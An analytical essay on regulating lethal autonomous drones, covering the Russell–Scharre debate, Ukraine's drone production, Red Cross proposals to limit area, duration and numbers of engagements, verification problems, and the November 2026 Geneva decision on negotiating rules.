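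Somebody has to unpack and launch autonomous drones, so "unlimited" is an exaggeration. If that takes five minutes per drone, 10,000 drones need about 830 hours of work, or one day's work for roughly 100 people. But 10,000 simultaneous strikes with piloted drones would take 30,000 people, even at the lowest Ukrainian crew size of three.

A smaller force also leaves fewer people who might refuse. A ruler who wants to massacre civilians has always needed soldiers to do it. Suppose each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody, independently of the others. Among 30,000 people, someone is practically certain to do so. Among 100 the chance is 63 per cent, and among five it is 5 per cent. The people who load the drones may not even know what the software will attack. Refusal has been a poor safeguard, since soldiers have carried out many massacres on orders and one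 refusal seldom stops an attack, but a weapon that can be used with almost nobody's consent removes even that protection.

### Scharre's reply and the drone war since

The 2018 article was a reply to Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's first policy on these weapons. In December 2017 he dismissed the film as "very much science fiction" in a piece excerpted by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked. According to Mind Matters (2018), he thought the story depended on four doubtful assumptions: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. He also said that terrorists could already get the basic technology.

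Russell and his co-authors replied that the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. This was weak evidence for their main claim, because the larger Switchblade that Replicator bought has an operator who picks the target.

Ukraine's output supports Russell's argument that drones could be mass-produced. Ukraine says it makes 10 million a year, and its crews sometimes send several after one soldier. But Ukraine builds them to fight an army, so this doesn't refute Scharre's doubt that governments would use them as weapons of mass destruction.

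The record on defences is mixed. Jamming and other obstacles stop most Ukrainian drones that lack AI-assisted navigation, which supports Scharre. But jamming works mainly by cutting the pilot's link or confusing satellite navigation, and a drone that navigates and finds targets on its own doesn't need either. Guns, nets and interceptors would still work against such a drone, but while armies have these defences around their own positions, few towns have them.

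The war in Ukraine has hardly tested the claim that a few people could launch a mass attack, because Ukraine has relied on tens of thousands of pilots for its numbers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that autonomous weapons that target people could increasingly reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. This is a forecast, like Scharre's.

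### The Red Cross limits

The Red Cross starts from the problem that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, yet the law requires that person to judge whether the attack is lawful. At the UN talks in September, the Red Cross said that people must therefore control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", according to a transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, but this doesn't always require direct control over the weapon.

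Limits on area and duration help because they reduce what the weapon can encounter. Suppose that four civilian car journeys begin every hour in each square kilometre of a district. If a drone searches one square kilometre for 15 minutes, about one journey will begin there during the search, and a commander can look at recent pictures and make a reasonable judgment. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, 2,400 journeys will begin there, and nobody can foresee where all those cars will be.

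The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also restrict what the weapons may attack. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. These remain military objectives wherever they are used, while a house can become a lawful target when soldiers fire from it and may be an ordinary home again by the time a drone arrives.

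The proposed limits do not specify figures. In September the Red Cross pointed out that the draft under discussion set no maximum area or duration, and presented this as flexibility, because the right limit at sea differs from the right limit in a town. But a commander could then comply by choosing a limit of 10,000 attacks, provided he could defend his judgment about all of them.

### What a limit on numbers would count

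The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have states restrict "the scale of the operation", including the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of autonomous engagements. The effect of a numerical limit depends heavily on whether an army counts weapons, targets or engagements. The table assumes that the limit is 100, that a commander has 500 single-use drones, and that it takes three drones to destroy a vehicle.

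| What the limit counts | What the fleet could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Launch 100 drones and destroy about 33 vehicles | A large drone with six missiles counts the same as a small one |
| Targets | Use 300 drones to destroy 100 vehicles | Software must recognise when two drones have found the same vehicle, and a whole convoy might count as one target |
| Engagements | Make 100 attacks and destroy about 33 vehicles | Drones must share a running total |

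Engagements seem the best unit for a numerical limit, since each one is a separate chance to hit the wrong thing. A limit on engagements must apply to the whole operation. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can make only one attack, so a limit of one engagement per drone would allow 10,000 drones to make 10,000 attacks.

The draft does not make clear what counts as a single system. It describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other components that work together. If one program coordinates 500 drones, they could count as a single system, and a limit of 20 engagements would cover them all. If an army ran the same drones separately, each could have its own limit of 20. An army could therefore avoid a strict limit by coordinating its weapons less, which would probably make them more dangerous.

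Armies could also evade the limits through how they define "attack". An army that treats a month of strikes by 10,000 drones as one attack needs only one judgment from a commander. But if each drone's search area counts as a separate attack and takes ten minutes to assess, 500 drones require 83 hours of planning, and the limits would bring back the shortage of people that autonomy was supposed to solve. Supporters of the Red Cross proposal might reasonably reply that an army should make fewer attacks if it doesn't have enough people to judge them.

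A limit on the number of attacks also requires keeping count while the drones are flying. The coordinating software could do this, but a jammed drone can't report an attack or learn that the limit has been reached. One solution is to divide the allowance before launch. A commander who wants at most 100 attacks could give 100 drones permission to make one each and let the other 400 only search. The limit then holds even if every communication link fails. However, if the enemy shoots down 30 of the 100 before they attack, their permissions are lost and the force can make only 70 attacks.

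### Verifying a limit in software

Small drones are much easier to hide than missile silos, which inspectors can count from a satellite and an owner can't quickly build. If each drone weighs 10 kilograms when packed, 10,000 of them weigh 100 tonnes, which is a few lorry loads. A limit on engagements may be even harder to inspect, because it can be a single number in a file that the owner could change after the inspectors leave.

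Inspectors could check some limits by examining hardware. A drone with a 20-minute battery can't search for six hours, whatever its software allows, though an army could launch a new wave every 20 minutes. If a separate component limits each drone's attacks, inspectors could examine that component instead of all the software.

Sampling would help with software that inspectors are allowed to examine. If 1 per cent of 10,000 drones run a forbidden version, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspectors would need an approved version to compare with the software on the drones, and would have to know that the approved version enforces the limit and trust that the owner had shown them the whole fleet.

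Governments seem unwilling to allow anything so intrusive. On 4 September, Turkey said that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. On 2 September, Russia had called even the draft's paragraph on internal investigations an attempt to interfere in states' affairs and asked for its deletion, the UN record shows. Pakistan replied that the paragraph did not prescribe any particular institution or procedure. It also argued that investigators can't establish what happened unless designers make the weapons' decisions traceable and explainable from the start.

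The group's definition creates another problem for inspectors. The chair explained on 4 September that a weapon's classification depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An army might have 10,000 drones that need a person to select each target, and a stored update that would let them select their own. Until it installed the update, the army could truthfully say that the drones cannot select their own targets.

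For now, outsiders could check compliance mainly after the fact, using wreckage, satellite pictures and any records the army chose to release. This evidence might show that a force had attacked far outside a declared area. It would be much less useful for proving that the force had made 120 autonomous attacks instead of 100, because wreckage doesn't show who or what selected the target.

### How the draft became weaker

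On 1 September Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to keep a paragraph with restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The chair's suggested changes had already dropped the restriction on number of engagements. Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the Red Cross asked for it to be restored. The Red Cross said it gave useful, concrete guidance about what "scale" means and was not mere repetition.

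According to a UN transcript, the chair circulated a revised text on 3 September and said this part essentially followed the group's 2023 report. It is unclear whether the version the group adopted the next day again included the number of engagements.

States also disagreed about how firm the limits should be. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada said it did not regard the measures as existing obligations, or as a set that states must apply together. The Red Cross accepted "can", because users must be able to impose the limits even if they don't always do so, but insisted that all the measures were necessary.

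The chair removed another paragraph, apparently the one under which states would refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers and the risk of diversion. The rules on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons would have been among the few in the draft to address Russell's fear that the weapons will spread, rather than how a responsible army uses them.

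### Binding rules, national measures or neither

Around 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The main argument for binding rules is that national policies will differ and can change. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

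The United States prefers to work out how existing law applies and leave states to implement it. In September its delegation proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegation also opposed a separate ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, saying existing prohibitions cover them. India wanted a forum for states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

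Russia comes closest to resisting both approaches. It accepts that existing law applies and that human control matters, but it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of control. Its objection to the paragraph on investigations shows that it also dislikes international rules on what national measures must contain.

Some governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, lists France among the powers that opposed a binding law in November. In September, however, France had said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it was prepared to compromise. China committed itself to very little by supporting the development of rules and a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

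### The Geneva decision

The decision of 21 November came at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch and two other groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

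Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

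All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so one government can block a text. Some observers and former officers therefore want states to consider another forum, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could be stricter, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, leaving some of the largest fleets outside the rules. Waiting also has a drawback, because if the experts use their full two years, Drone Dominance should have delivered its 340,000 drones before they finish.

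### Limits that only some armies obey

One military objection is that a limit on numbers restrains only those who comply. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* made a similar point about a 2015 open letter, doubting that a ban would matter to people who wanted to build the weapons. Suppose two rivals agree to own no more than 1,000 target-selecting drones each. At $3,000 a drone, one of them could secretly build 9,000 more for $27 million, and the other might not find out until the drones were used against it.

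This is a serious objection to a cap on stockpiles, particularly when inspectors can't verify it. It is less convincing against limits on use, because an army can benefit from those even if its enemy doesn't adopt them. If a shared fault makes 10,000 drones mistake buses for troop carriers, a rule that they must stop for human review after every 50 attacks limits the mistaken attacks before the first review to 50.

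Limits on use can put defenders at a disadvantage. Singapore told the UN group that incoming threats may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. If a ship's guns have to stop after 20 engagements, an enemy who knows the limit could send more than 20 missiles. Keeping the limit secret would protect the ship but prevent outsiders from verifying it. A sensible rule would therefore allow far more engagements for guns that shoot at missiles over open sea than for drones that search for vehicles near a town.

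The Red Cross approach allows for this difference, because commanders would choose the limits for each attack. It would also let an army under pressure raise its limits from one week to the next. If the rules set no numerical limits, the army would break them only if its commanders could no longer foresee what their weapons would do.
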